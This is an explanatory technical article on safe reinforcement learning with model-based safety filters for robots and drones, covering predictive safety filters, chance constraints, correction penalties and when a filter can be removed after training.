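# Safe reinforcement learning with a model-based safety guide, and when the guide can be removed after training

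## What a safety guide is, and why anyone would remove it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. A safety guide sits between the agent and the machine it controls. The guide uses a model of how the machine moves to check each action the agent proposes, then passes on the safe ones and replaces the unsafe ones. Engineers also call it a safety filter, a shield, a safeguard or run time assurance.

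Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) use the name "safety guide" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*. They combine the guide with a correction penalty, so the agent loses points during training whenever the guide has to correct it. If the penalty works, the agent learns to respect the limits without help, and the engineers can switch the guide off once training ends. By contrast, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) advises engineers to train with a guide and keep it running afterwards.

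### Learning by trial and error

At each time step $t$, the machine is in a state $s_t$, which for a drone would include its position, speed and tilt. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, such as an amount of thrust, and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which is a single number. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. When actions are continuous, the policy often produces a bell curve over possible actions and draws one at random, so a wider curve makes the agent explore more.

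The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less. It equals $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In their drone simulation, Pfrommer and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and the step to 0.02 seconds, so a crash one second (fifty steps) ahead counts about 8 per cent as much as an immediate crash.

Training means searching for the parameters that make the expected return, $J$, as large as possible. The policy gradient is a formula for the direction in which to search. The agent completes $N$ runs with its present policy, and the training program computes

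$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{runs}}\ \sum_{t} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The inner sum goes over the steps of one run, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $G_t$ is the return from that step onwards. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more probable. Multiplying it by the return makes actions that came before a high return more probable relative to those that came before a low one. If the policy is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, each action $a$ shifts the mean in proportion to $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$ times the return, so the mean moves up if actions above it turn out better than actions below it. The program takes a small step along the gradient, collects new runs and repeats.

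The formula doesn't describe the physics of the machine, so nobody has to supply a model. But the agent finds out that an action is bad only by taking it, or a similar one, and scoring poorly.

In a video game, a failed attempt means a restart. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to place objects in a factory, where some of the behaviours it might try would damage the arm or nearby equipment, or injure a worker. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that a robot built for reinforcement learning research gradually wore holes in its own feet while learning. In *Robotic World Model* (2025), a policy that kept learning while in operation exploited small errors in its learned model of the world, and collided or otherwise failed more than 20 times on average. Those failures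 happened in a simulator and served as useful corrections. On a large legged robot, each one could break something, and a person or a separate recovery program would have to put the robot back on its feet.

Many engineers do all their training in simulation, but a simulator may leave out whatever makes the real environment difficult. Hamilton and colleagues point out that policies can perform poorly when they move from simulation to the real world. A guide instead lets the agent explore on the real machine, within limits. Much of the research on guides also takes place in simulation, however, so there is less direct evidence that they make learning on hardware safe than the motivation might suggest.

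### Why being safe now is not enough

Engineers write safety rules as constraints on the state. The distance to the wall must not drop below zero, or the drone must not tilt past a certain angle. The safe set is the collection of all states in which the constraints hold. (Terms differ between authors, and some reserve "safe set" for the stricter notion introduced below.)

A guide that only kept the next state inside the safe set would fail, because a crash can become unavoidable before any constraint is violated. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle heading straight for a wall. With speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $b$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared therefore needs 25 metres. At 15 metres from the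 wall, the car still satisfies every constraint, but a crash is already certain. Even with the brakes fully on, it would hit the wall after about 0.9 seconds at almost 13 metres per second. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state.

So the guide has to work with a smaller set, one from which the machine can always stay out of trouble. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, define it compactly as the largest set $\mathcal{K}$ that satisfies

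$$\mathcal{K} = \{\, x \in \mathcal{X} \;\mid\; \text{some allowed action } u \text{ gives } f(x,u) \in \mathcal{K} \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the safe set and $f$ is the model that predicts the next state. Any subset of the safe set with this property, that some allowed action always leads back into it, is a controlled-invariant set. $\mathcal{K}$ is the largest of them.

The definition works because it refers to itself. The next state must also lie in $\mathcal{K}$, so a suitable action must exist there too, and so on for ever. For the car, $\mathcal{K}$ contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves at least the braking distance. If the car starts to brake at exactly 25 metres, it still has 6.25 metres left when it has slowed to 10 metres per second, which is exactly what it needs to stop from that speed, and it stays in the set throughout. A weaker definition is easy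 to write by accident. The one that Hamilton and colleagues print requires only an action that keeps the next state within the constraints, and the car at 15 metres, which can no longer stop in time, would pass that test for most of a second.

You can work out the set by hand for a car on a straight line, but a realistic robot requires serious computation. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the classical method calculates the largest such set on a grid of states, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Many guides therefore use a smaller set. Some use a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive where the system is safe and whose rate of decrease the guide limits. Others use model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead with a model and checks that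 the plan ends somewhere safe.

Either way, the result depends on how accurate the model is. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a guide that assumes 8 will intervene far too late.

### What the guide does at each step

At each step the base policy, meaning the learned policy before any correction, proposes an action. The guide predicts where that action would lead. If the machine could still stay safe afterwards, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the guide substitutes another, most often the safe action closest to the proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this rule as

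$$\Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde u - u\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,\tilde u) \le 0,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the proposal, and the condition $s \le 0$ picks out the actions that are safe in that state. Other guides simply hand control to a fixed backup controller, such as one that brakes as hard as it can. The machine carries out whatever the guide lets through. The difference between the proposal and the action that the guide lets through is the correction.

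Constrained reinforcement learning is a different approach to safety, with a looser standard. It attaches a cost $c$ to each violation and requires only that the expected total stay within a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(s_k,a_k)\Big] \le d.$$

Suppose a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run. A policy that crashes in one run in a hundred satisfies the constraint exactly. An average of this kind may be the right measure for gearbox wear, but it clearly is not for collisions with people. Oh and colleagues object to the whole formulation because it permits rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs. In practice, the agent also usually has to estimate the costs from experience, so it breaks the constraints while it learns where they are.

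A guide, by contrast, applies its limit at every step from the start of training. This does not always rule out violations. The guide of Pfrommer and colleagues, for example, enforces chance constraints, which allow a violation with at most a small stated probability.

### A cart in front of a wall

An example much simpler than the car shows the problem with removing a guide. A cart stands 0.5 metres from a wall. Each action is the distance the cart moves towards the wall in one step before stopping. Because the cart has no momentum, it can stay safe from any position in front of the wall, so the safe set is itself controlled-invariant.

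The base policy proposes to move the cart 0.9 metres. The closest safe action is 0.5 metres, so the guide uses that instead, and the cart stops at the wall without hitting it. The correction is 0.4 metres.

In this guided run (a run with the guide switched on), the cart parks neatly. In an unguided run, the same policy with the same parameters drives the cart into the wall with 0.4 metres still to go. The policy's proposal was unsafe, but nobody could tell that from watching the guided run or reading a log of the cart's positions.

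More training does not necessarily fix this. If the reward depends only on where the cart ends up, proposals of 0.6, 0.9 and 3 metres all receive the same reward, an effect that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The return in the policy gradient is then identical for all of them and does not favour 0.5 over 0.9. Penalising corrections makes 0.5 the better proposal. If the penalty is the square of the correction, it is 0.16 for a proposal of 0.9 metres, 0.01 for 0.6 metres and zero for 0.5 metres.

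### Reasons to remove the guide

The guide keeps the cart off the wall, but it takes computing time, which is the most concrete reason to remove it. A guide typically solves an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained policy needs only one quick pass through a neural network.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured the gap for teams of robots that share a space. Their guide has to keep every pair of robots apart, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the team size, from 3 pairs for 3 robots to 190 pairs for 20. For 20 robots, the guide took 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds per robot for the policy. The guide used a third of the time available between commands, so it is still fast enough at this size. The information it requires may be a bigger obstacle than the computing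 time. A joint guide requires the state and proposed action of every robot at every step, which means constant communication with a central computer, whereas the policies in this study act on what each robot senses nearby.

Sensor noise is another reason to remove the guide. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train humanoid robots, which have little spare computing power and only an inaccurate estimate of their own state. A guide relies on that estimate, so if the sensors place the cart 0.6 metres from the wall when the true distance is 0.5, the guide will approve a move of 0.6 metres and its guarantee will fail. This is only a limited argument for removal, because the base policy reads the same noisy sensors. But a guide on a noisy robot provides less safety than it would in theory, so removing it gives up less.

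The policy and the guide can also work against each other. Pfrommer and colleagues describe a base policy that repeatedly heads for the boundary of the safe set and is pushed back by the guide each time. Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of the same behaviour, called "chattering". Cao and Borrelli add that a constantly active guide can take the machine far from the behaviour its designers intended, because the guide puts the constraints ahead of the task.

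The conflict is not obviously a reason to remove the guide. If training with a correction penalty succeeds, the base policy rarely proposes anything unsafe, so the guide rarely intervenes and the conflict disappears while the guide is still on. The conflict persists only if training fails, and then switching the guide off would be dangerous. The conflict is a good argument for the penalty, but the case for removal rests mainly on computing time and communication, so it depends on the hardware.

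### The risk

A guide guarantees that the corrected actions are safe, but Cao and Borrelli point out that this guarantee does not extend to the policy that proposed the original actions. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy trained only with a guide "may never internalize the constraint". Hamilton and colleagues call the result dependence, meaning that the agent performs well with the guide but markedly worse without it. They conclude that training with a guide always carries this risk.

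Removing the guide can be very risky. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, while a guide corrected its actions. When they switched the guide off, the policy collided in 98 per cent of episodes. They trace the failure to two effects of the guide. The first is the aliasing seen in the cart example, where the guide hides the consequences of an unsafe proposal. The second is that a good guide keeps the machine away from near-collisions, so the training data contain hardly any. Once the guide is off, a small error can carry the machine into a situation the policy has not been trained to handle.

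But in the same paper, the team also trained policies to imitate the guide's corrected actions, including in artificial near-collision situations that the robots never had to enter. Without the guide, the policies that acted only on what each robot could sense nearby had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes on the training scenes. The drone of Pfrommer and colleagues, trained with a correction penalty, also reached the full length of its simulated episodes after they removed the guide. Whether a base policy can do without its guide evidently depends on how it was trained.

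For any particular system, engineers need to know whether the base policy becomes safe by itself, and how to check this before the machine runs without protection. An unguided run on the real machine tests the base policy directly, but risks the accident that the guide was there to prevent. A guided run is harmless, but engineers can learn as little from its log of positions as from the cart's. They can instead record the policy's proposed actions and measure the guide's corrections. This would immediately reveal the cart's dependence on the guide, but the record covers only the states that the guide allowed the machine to reach.

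## A guide built from model predictive control

Pfrommer and colleagues build their guide from model predictive control (MPC), a method that chemical plants and oil refineries also use.

An MPC controller uses a model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead from the current state over the next few steps. It picks the lowest-cost sequence that keeps the machine within its limits, then carries out only the first action. At the next step it measures the state again and makes a new plan, which keeps prediction errors from building up.

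A guide minimizes the size of the correction to the first action. The plan only has to bring the machine to safety, not accomplish the task.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call a guide of this kind a predictive safety filter. Pfrommer and colleagues describe such filters as the closest work to their own. If the model is exact, the filter solves this problem at every step:

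$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal X,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S_T.$$

Here $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the base policy's proposal, $x_0$ is the current state, and $N$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the sets of permitted states and actions. The terminal safe set $\mathcal S_T$ contains states from which the engineers already have a controller that keeps the machine safe forever. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests the neighbourhood of a stable resting state as one choice.

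The terminal set can be small, because any state from which a plan reaches it is safe too, so nobody has to calculate the largest controlled-invariant set in advance. But a small terminal set with a short horizon makes the guide overcautious. For example, the guide for the car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared might use "standing still in front of the wall" as its terminal set and plan five steps of half a second each. Each step of full braking slows the car by 4 metres per second. After the proposed action four steps remain, enough to stop from 16 metres per second, so the guide would never let the car go faster than that, even with the wall a kilometre away. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name short horizons and model uncertainty as the main causes of overcautious interventions. They enlarge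 the terminal set with backup plans that the guide has already computed.

Sometimes the solver finds no plan of full length. The rest of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set and is one step shorter, so the filter solves the problem again with a horizon of $N-1$. If the solver keeps failing at full length, the horizon shrinks until the machine reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over. With an exact model, one successful plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the machine safe forever.

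Real models have errors, and Wabersich and Zeilinger deal with them by tightening the limits along the plan. At planned step $i$, each limit shrinks by the fraction

$$\eta_i = \eta\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\eta$ reflects the size of the errors and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects how quickly feedback can bring the machine back to its planned path. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with $\eta = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, which shrinks the limits by 38 per cent at the twentieth and last step. The plan then has to end within about 19 degrees of hanging straight down, instead of 30.

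Wabersich and Zeilinger's main theorem is that, for any amount of tightening, if the model error is small enough, the machine will satisfy all its constraints at every future step with at least a chosen probability, provided that the first problem has a solution. The theorem doesn't give the size of that error, so they suggest finding it by simulation, lowering the permitted error until every simulated run stays within the tightened limits.

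The pendulum had to swing up from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees, while the program learned its model from the data. It succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, and broke no limits, while the same learning policy without the filter did break them. The filter also intervened less often as training went on. Wabersich and Zeilinger attribute this to the model, which became more accurate and so let the filter approve more actions. If the guide's model was improving during training, a drop in corrections is therefore weak evidence that the base policy can stay safe without the guide.

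### Correcting a distribution

The predictive safety filter corrects an action that the policy has already chosen. The guide of Pfrommer and colleagues intervenes before that choice. Their base policy produces a bell curve over actions, or Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$, a matrix that describes the spread. The guide returns the closest bell curve that meets the constraints, and the agent draws its action from that one. (The proof that the guide can go, in the next section, compares these two distributions.)

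At each step the guide solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu^a_0,\Sigma^a_0)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_\theta,\Sigma_\theta)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mu^s_{t+1}=A\mu^s_t+B\mu^a_t, && 0\le t<H\\
& \Pr[s_t\notin\mathcal S]<\epsilon, && 0\le t<H\\
& \Pr[s_H\notin\mathcal S_T]<\epsilon\\
& \mu^a_t\in\mathcal U, && t>0.
\end{aligned}$$

The superscripts $s$ and $a$ mark states and actions, $H$ is the horizon, $\mathcal S$ is the safe set, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest acceptable probability of a violation.

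A Gaussian policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so it can rarely satisfy a limit with certainty. The guide therefore uses chance constraints. It treats its model as exact, so the only randomness comes from the policy's exploration. The probability in Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem instead reflects uncertainty about the model.

The first line measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two bell curves over $m$ action variables it equals

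$$\tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{\det\Sigma_\theta}{\det\Sigma^a_0}-m+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_\theta^{-1}\Sigma^a_0\big)+(\mu_\theta-\mu^a_0)^{\top}\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(\mu_\theta-\mu^a_0)\Big].$$

Pfrommer and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which makes no difference to which distribution comes out closest. With a single action variable and standard deviations $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_0$, the formula becomes

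$$\log\frac{\sigma_\theta}{\sigma_0}-\frac12+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}+\frac{(\mu_\theta-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}.$$

The last term penalizes moving the mean, and the penalty is smaller when the base policy has a wide spread. The first term grows without limit as $\sigma_0$ approaches zero, so the guide can narrow the agent's exploration but never stop it entirely.

Suppose the cart from the previous section is 0.5 metres from its wall, and the base policy proposes a move with a mean of 0.45 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. About 31 per cent of draws would hit the wall. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the guide replaces this distribution with the closest permitted bell curve, which has a mean of 0.385 metres and a standard deviation of 0.050 metres.

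KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and Pfrommer and colleagues choose the order that makes the problem convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum a solver finds is the lowest point overall. Every term of the one-variable formula is convex in $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. In the opposite order, the formula would contain $+\log\sigma_0$ and a division by $\sigma_0^2$, and its graph would bend downwards wherever the means agree and $\sigma_0$ exceeds about 1.7 times $\sigma_\theta$.

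With several action variables, the solver uses a matrix square root $\bar\Sigma$, where $\Sigma=\bar\Sigma\bar\Sigma^{\top}$, in place of the standard deviation. The objective is convex in $\bar\Sigma$ if, for instance, $\bar\Sigma$ is constrained to be symmetric and positive definite.

### The rest of the plan

The model is linear, $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$, and the guide knows the matrices $A$ and $B$ exactly. A linear model turns one bell curve into another, so the guide needs to track only the mean and the spread. Only the first action is random. The later ones are single planned values, and the spread of the state at planned step $t$ is simply

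$$\bar\Sigma^s_t=A^{t-1}B\,\bar\Sigma^a_0, \qquad t\ge 1.$$

(Pfrommer and colleagues print the power as $t$, which is one step too many.)

The plan includes no randomness in the later actions, so that the base policy has as much freedom as possible, although the agent will keep exploring. The plan also leaves out the guide's ability to replan, which works in the agent's favour. If the first sampled action tilts the drone too far, the planned later actions stay the same, whereas in reality the guide would make a new plan from the tilted position.

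The safe set and the terminal set must both be polyhedra, flat-sided shapes that a list of linear inequalities can describe. But true terminal sets are often curved. The car's terminal set has a curved boundary because its braking distance grows with the square of its speed, and the drone's has the same kind of boundary. Pfrommer and colleagues fit a polygon inside the drone's set.

For the car, the polygon's edge could be a straight line from standstill at the wall to 20 metres per second at 25 metres. This limits the car to 10 metres per second at 12.5 metres, although it could stop from 14. The polygon also loses the invariance that the theory relies on. Half a second of full braking from the corner at 25 metres brings the car to 16 metres and 16 metres per second, where the limit is only 12.8. The car can still stop in time, but it has left the polygon. An inner approximation of an invariant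 set is therefore not necessarily invariant, and the next optimisation may have no solution.

In that case the guide of Pfrommer and colleagues relaxes its constraints by adding a slack variable to each one. It then solves the problem again, with a penalty for each violation in proportion to its size. This always produces an action, but not necessarily a safe one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, extend this idea because small deviations from the model can make the original filter fail. They add a second, softened problem that always has a solution, and prove that it steers the machine back towards the states where the original filter works.

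### From a probability to a margin

Pfrommer and colleagues use two steps to replace conditions such as $\Pr[s_t\notin\mathcal S]<\epsilon$ with ordinary inequalities, because a solver cannot use such conditions directly. Testing them by random sampling would take far too many samples when $\epsilon$ is small and would make the optimization problem nonconvex.

Suppose $r$ inequalities $u_i^{\top}s\le v_i$ describe the safe set. A state is unsafe if it breaks at least one of them, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If each is at most $\epsilon/r$, then

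$$\Pr[s\notin\mathcal S]\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{r}\Pr[u_i^{\top}s>v_i]\ \le\ r\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{r}=\epsilon.$$

Each single inequality involves only the number $u_i^{\top}s$, which follows a bell curve with mean $u_i^{\top}\mu^s_t$ and standard deviation $\lVert\bar\Sigma_t^{s\top}u_i\rVert_2$. Let $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the number of standard deviations above the mean that a share $p$ of draws stay below. The probability of exceeding $v_i$ is at most $\epsilon/r$ exactly when

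$$v_i-u_i^{\top}\mu^s_t\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{r}\Big)\,\big\lVert\bar\Sigma_t^{s\top}u_i\big\rVert_2.$$

The mean must stay at least a certain number of standard deviations away from the limit. This is a second-order cone constraint, a convex type that standard solvers handle well. The constraint must use the square root $\bar\Sigma$ because the margin is convex in $\bar\Sigma$ but concave in the covariance itself, so using the covariance would make the constraint non-convex.

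Three inequalities define the simulated drone's safe set. The height must be at least 0.05, and the tilt must be at least −0.45 radians and at most 0.45 radians. Splitting the tolerance of 0.01 equally gives each inequality 0.0033, which corresponds to a margin of 2.71 standard deviations. For example, if the tilt has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, its mean must stay below $0.45-2.71\times0.02\approx0.396$ radians.

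The equal split is slightly wasteful, because a drone that leans far to the right is in no danger of leaning too far to the left. However, giving the whole tolerance to one side would raise the ceiling only to 0.403. Making the tolerance ten thousand times stricter, at one in a million, requires 4.97 standard deviations and lowers the ceiling only to 0.351. This small drop depends on the thin tails of the bell curve, and the calculation leaves out any error in the model.

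### How many failures the guarantee allows

Pfrommer and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds the expected number of unsafe states over $T$ training steps at $\epsilon T$. With their tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$, this allows 10,000 unsafe states in a million steps. An episode ends as soon as the drone breaks a limit, so each unsafe state would be a separate failure. If every step carried a 1 per cent risk, only about 8 per cent of episodes would reach the full 250 steps.

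The short argument for the bound also has a gap. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that, with probability $1-\epsilon$, the drawn action is safe and the later optimisations still have solutions. But the chance constraints limit the risk at each planned step separately, and an action that is safe at the first step may break a limit at the ninth. Over a horizon of 15 steps, the constraints only guarantee that the total risk stays below 15 per cent. If a drawn action leaves the next problem without a solution, the guide relaxes its constraints and the 1 per cent limit no longer applies. Splitting the tolerance over the steps, as well as over the three inequalities at each step, would largely close the gap. With 15 steps, the margin would rise from 2.71 to about 3.51 standard deviations.

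In the drone simulation, the agent broke no limits in a million training steps, which Pfrommer and colleagues credit to a buffer. An episode ends at a tilt of 0.5 radians, but the guide uses a limit of 0.45, which they shrink slightly further in practice. In the example above, a mean tilt of 0.396 lies 5.2 standard deviations below 0.5, so the chance of exceeding 0.5 in one step is about one in ten million. If the drone does drift past the guide's limit, the relaxed constraints let the guide bring it back before the episode ends. For safe training, the buffer therefore deserves at least as much attention as $\epsilon$.

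The simulator also used the same linear equations as the guide, so every prediction was exact. The linear model ignores the fact that a real quadrotor tilted by 0.45 radians gets about 10 per cent less lift from the same thrust than a level one. The zero shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how much model error the buffer could compensate for.

### Nonlinear and learned models

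*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) had already provided a solution for linear systems. It allows for any disturbance that stays within known bounds. A feedback rule pulls the machine back towards its planned path, and engineers calculate a region around the path, called a tube, that the machine cannot leave. They then tighten every limit by the width of the tube.

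In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) applied a similar method to a nonlinear drone model with 12 state variables. To bound the prediction error, they started the simulated drone in random states, tried random actions, and took the largest error, 0.0205. They also softened the constraints so that a plan always existed. When they also penalised corrections and started the drone in safe states, the agent broke a limit in 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for ordinary training. Each training step took about five times as long.

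The error bound was harder to establish for a real drone. The team used a simpler linear model, which produced many outliers and a largest error of 0.1267. Instead of using the largest error as the bound, they set it at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. This was a reasonable engineering choice, but some measured errors exceeded the bound, so the formal guarantee did not strictly cover those flights.

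If no good physical model is available, the guide can learn one. Oh and colleagues note that such methods generally still need a coarse model to start from, and an initial safe set with a backup controller. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) needs only recorded data from a safe but mediocre controller. It used 8,000 samples per task, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second. Five small neural networks learn the dynamics and each predicts its own tube. The guide approves a plan only if all five tubes stay within the limits.

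In most of their simulated tasks, the solver failed to find a plan in at most 2 per cent of steps, but for a two-jointed arm it failed in up to 39 per cent. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20 per cent off, reduced violations about tenfold. Computing time was also a limitation because it grows with the cube of the horizon, and the team kept the networks to 20 neurons per layer to make the problem manageable.

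An optimiser can also exploit a learned model by planning through regions where the networks have little data and their predictions happen to look safe. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, found that the guide of Gronauer and colleagues has no protection against this. Their own guide compares the random noise in the system with the disagreement between the networks, and rejects any plan that enters a region where the disagreement is too large. They prove that their predicted regions contain every state the machine could reach if the model is unbiased where the networks agree and does not underestimate the noise. Their main experiments used simplifications that break this guarantee, but the simulated agents still committed fewer violations than with the earlier guide. The optimisation remains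 slow to solve.

Other recent guides avoid planning with a model at every step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second policy entirely inside a learned model to make the corrections, until it passes a test. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep a small optimisation problem but learn its parameters by trial and error, and can still certify that the resulting filter is safe. In their simulations, the filter needed less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter. If guides like this work on real machines, computing time becomes a weaker reason to remove them.

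## The correction penalty and the proof that the guide can go

Engineers can safely switch off a guide only if the base policy no longer needs its corrections. Pfrommer and colleagues try to achieve this with a correction penalty, and they prove that a policy with the best possible penalized score needs no corrections. The short proof holds for a penalty of any size. But real training stops short of the best possible score, so the size of the penalty matters in practice.

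### The penalized score

In each state $s$ there are two bell curves over actions. One is the base policy's proposal, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$. The other is the guide's corrected version, $\pi_\theta^{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid s)$, from which the agent draws its action. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

$$J^p(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta^{\text{safe}}}\Big[\,r(s,a)-\beta\,d\big(\pi_\theta^{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

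The average covers the states and actions of guided runs, so the reward $r$ depends only on what the machine actually does. The distance $d$ is zero if the two bell curves are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets how many points the agent loses per unit of distance.

For the proof, any continuous distance of this kind will do. Pfrommer and colleagues chose the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the covariances,

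$$d=\lVert\mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_\theta\rVert_2^2+\lVert\Sigma_{\text{safe}}-\Sigma_\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

for its "numerical properties". In the cart example of the previous section, the base policy proposed a move with a mean of 0.45 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the guide changed these to 0.385 and 0.050. The distance is $0.065^2+(0.01-0.0025)^2\approx0.0043$, which costs the agent 0.0064 points if $\beta$ is 1.5. Almost all of it comes from the mean.

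This method penalizes the agent for proposing a risky distribution, even if the action drawn from it would have been harmless. Many other systems penalize the correction to a single drawn action, so there is no penalty when that action happens to be safe.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Pfrommer and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that when the parameters $\theta^*$ maximize $J^p$, the base policy and its corrected version are identical in every state the policy visits, except perhaps in a set of states with probability zero. They call such a policy safe, but they mean only that the guide would not correct it. The policy may still break a limit as often as the guide's tolerance $\epsilon$ allows.

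The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy, $\pi$, still needs corrections in states that it visits with positive probability, and let $D>0$ be the average distance $d$ in its guided runs. Now make the corrected version, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, the base policy.

The guide has nothing to change in $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. It already meets the constraints, and the closest permitted distribution to a permitted one is that distribution itself. The agent therefore draws the same actions as before with the same probabilities, reaches the same states and earns the same reward. But the penalty has gone, so

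$$J^p(\pi^{\text{safe}})-J^p(\pi)=\beta D>0.$$

The last step is to turn $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ into a neural network. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that their network can approximate any policy as closely as they like. Some choice of parameters then gives a policy that scores within $\beta D/2$ of $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and so beats $\pi$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is the best.

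Only the sign of $\beta$ matters in this argument. If the cart is 0.5 metres from the wall, proposals of 0.9 and 0.5 metres earn the same reward in a guided run before the penalty. With $\beta=0.001$, the penalty on the larger proposal is only 0.00016 points, but there is no extra reward to offset it.

Without a guide, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent can gain by being unsafe. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study an agent that loses $p$ points when it reaches a failure state. They prove that some finite $p$ makes every optimal controller safe and that any larger value works too. However, engineers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient value. Discounting is one complication. If a risky manoeuvre earns one extra point now and ends in a crash 50 steps later, a discount factor of 0.95 shrinks the crash penalty to about 8 per cent of its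 size, so $p$ has to exceed 13 to outweigh the extra point.

The result would also fail if the agent earned reward for its proposals instead of its executed actions. Cao and Borrelli analyse this case for imitation learning, where a network is scored on how closely its own output matches a demonstrator, who may be unsafe. Suppose the demonstrator moves the cart 0.9 metres, the wall is at 0.5, and the training loss is half the squared imitation error plus $\lambda$ times half the squared correction. The output that minimises this loss overshoots the wall by $0.4/(1+\lambda)$ metres, which is 3.6 centimetres for $\lambda=10$ and 4 millimetres for $\lambda=100$, but never zero. They show that, in general, the remaining violation equals the strength of the pull towards unsafe actions divided by $\lambda$.

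### What the proof takes for granted

The assumption about the network matters more than it seems to. Imagine that the cart starts either 0.5 metres or 1 metre from the wall, with equal probability, makes one move, and loses one point for every metre it stops short. The best safe policy is to drive up to the wall. But this network is so limited that it has to propose the same distance $c$ from both positions. For $c$ between 0.5 and 1, its average score is

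$$-\tfrac12(1-c)-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(c-0.5)^2,$$

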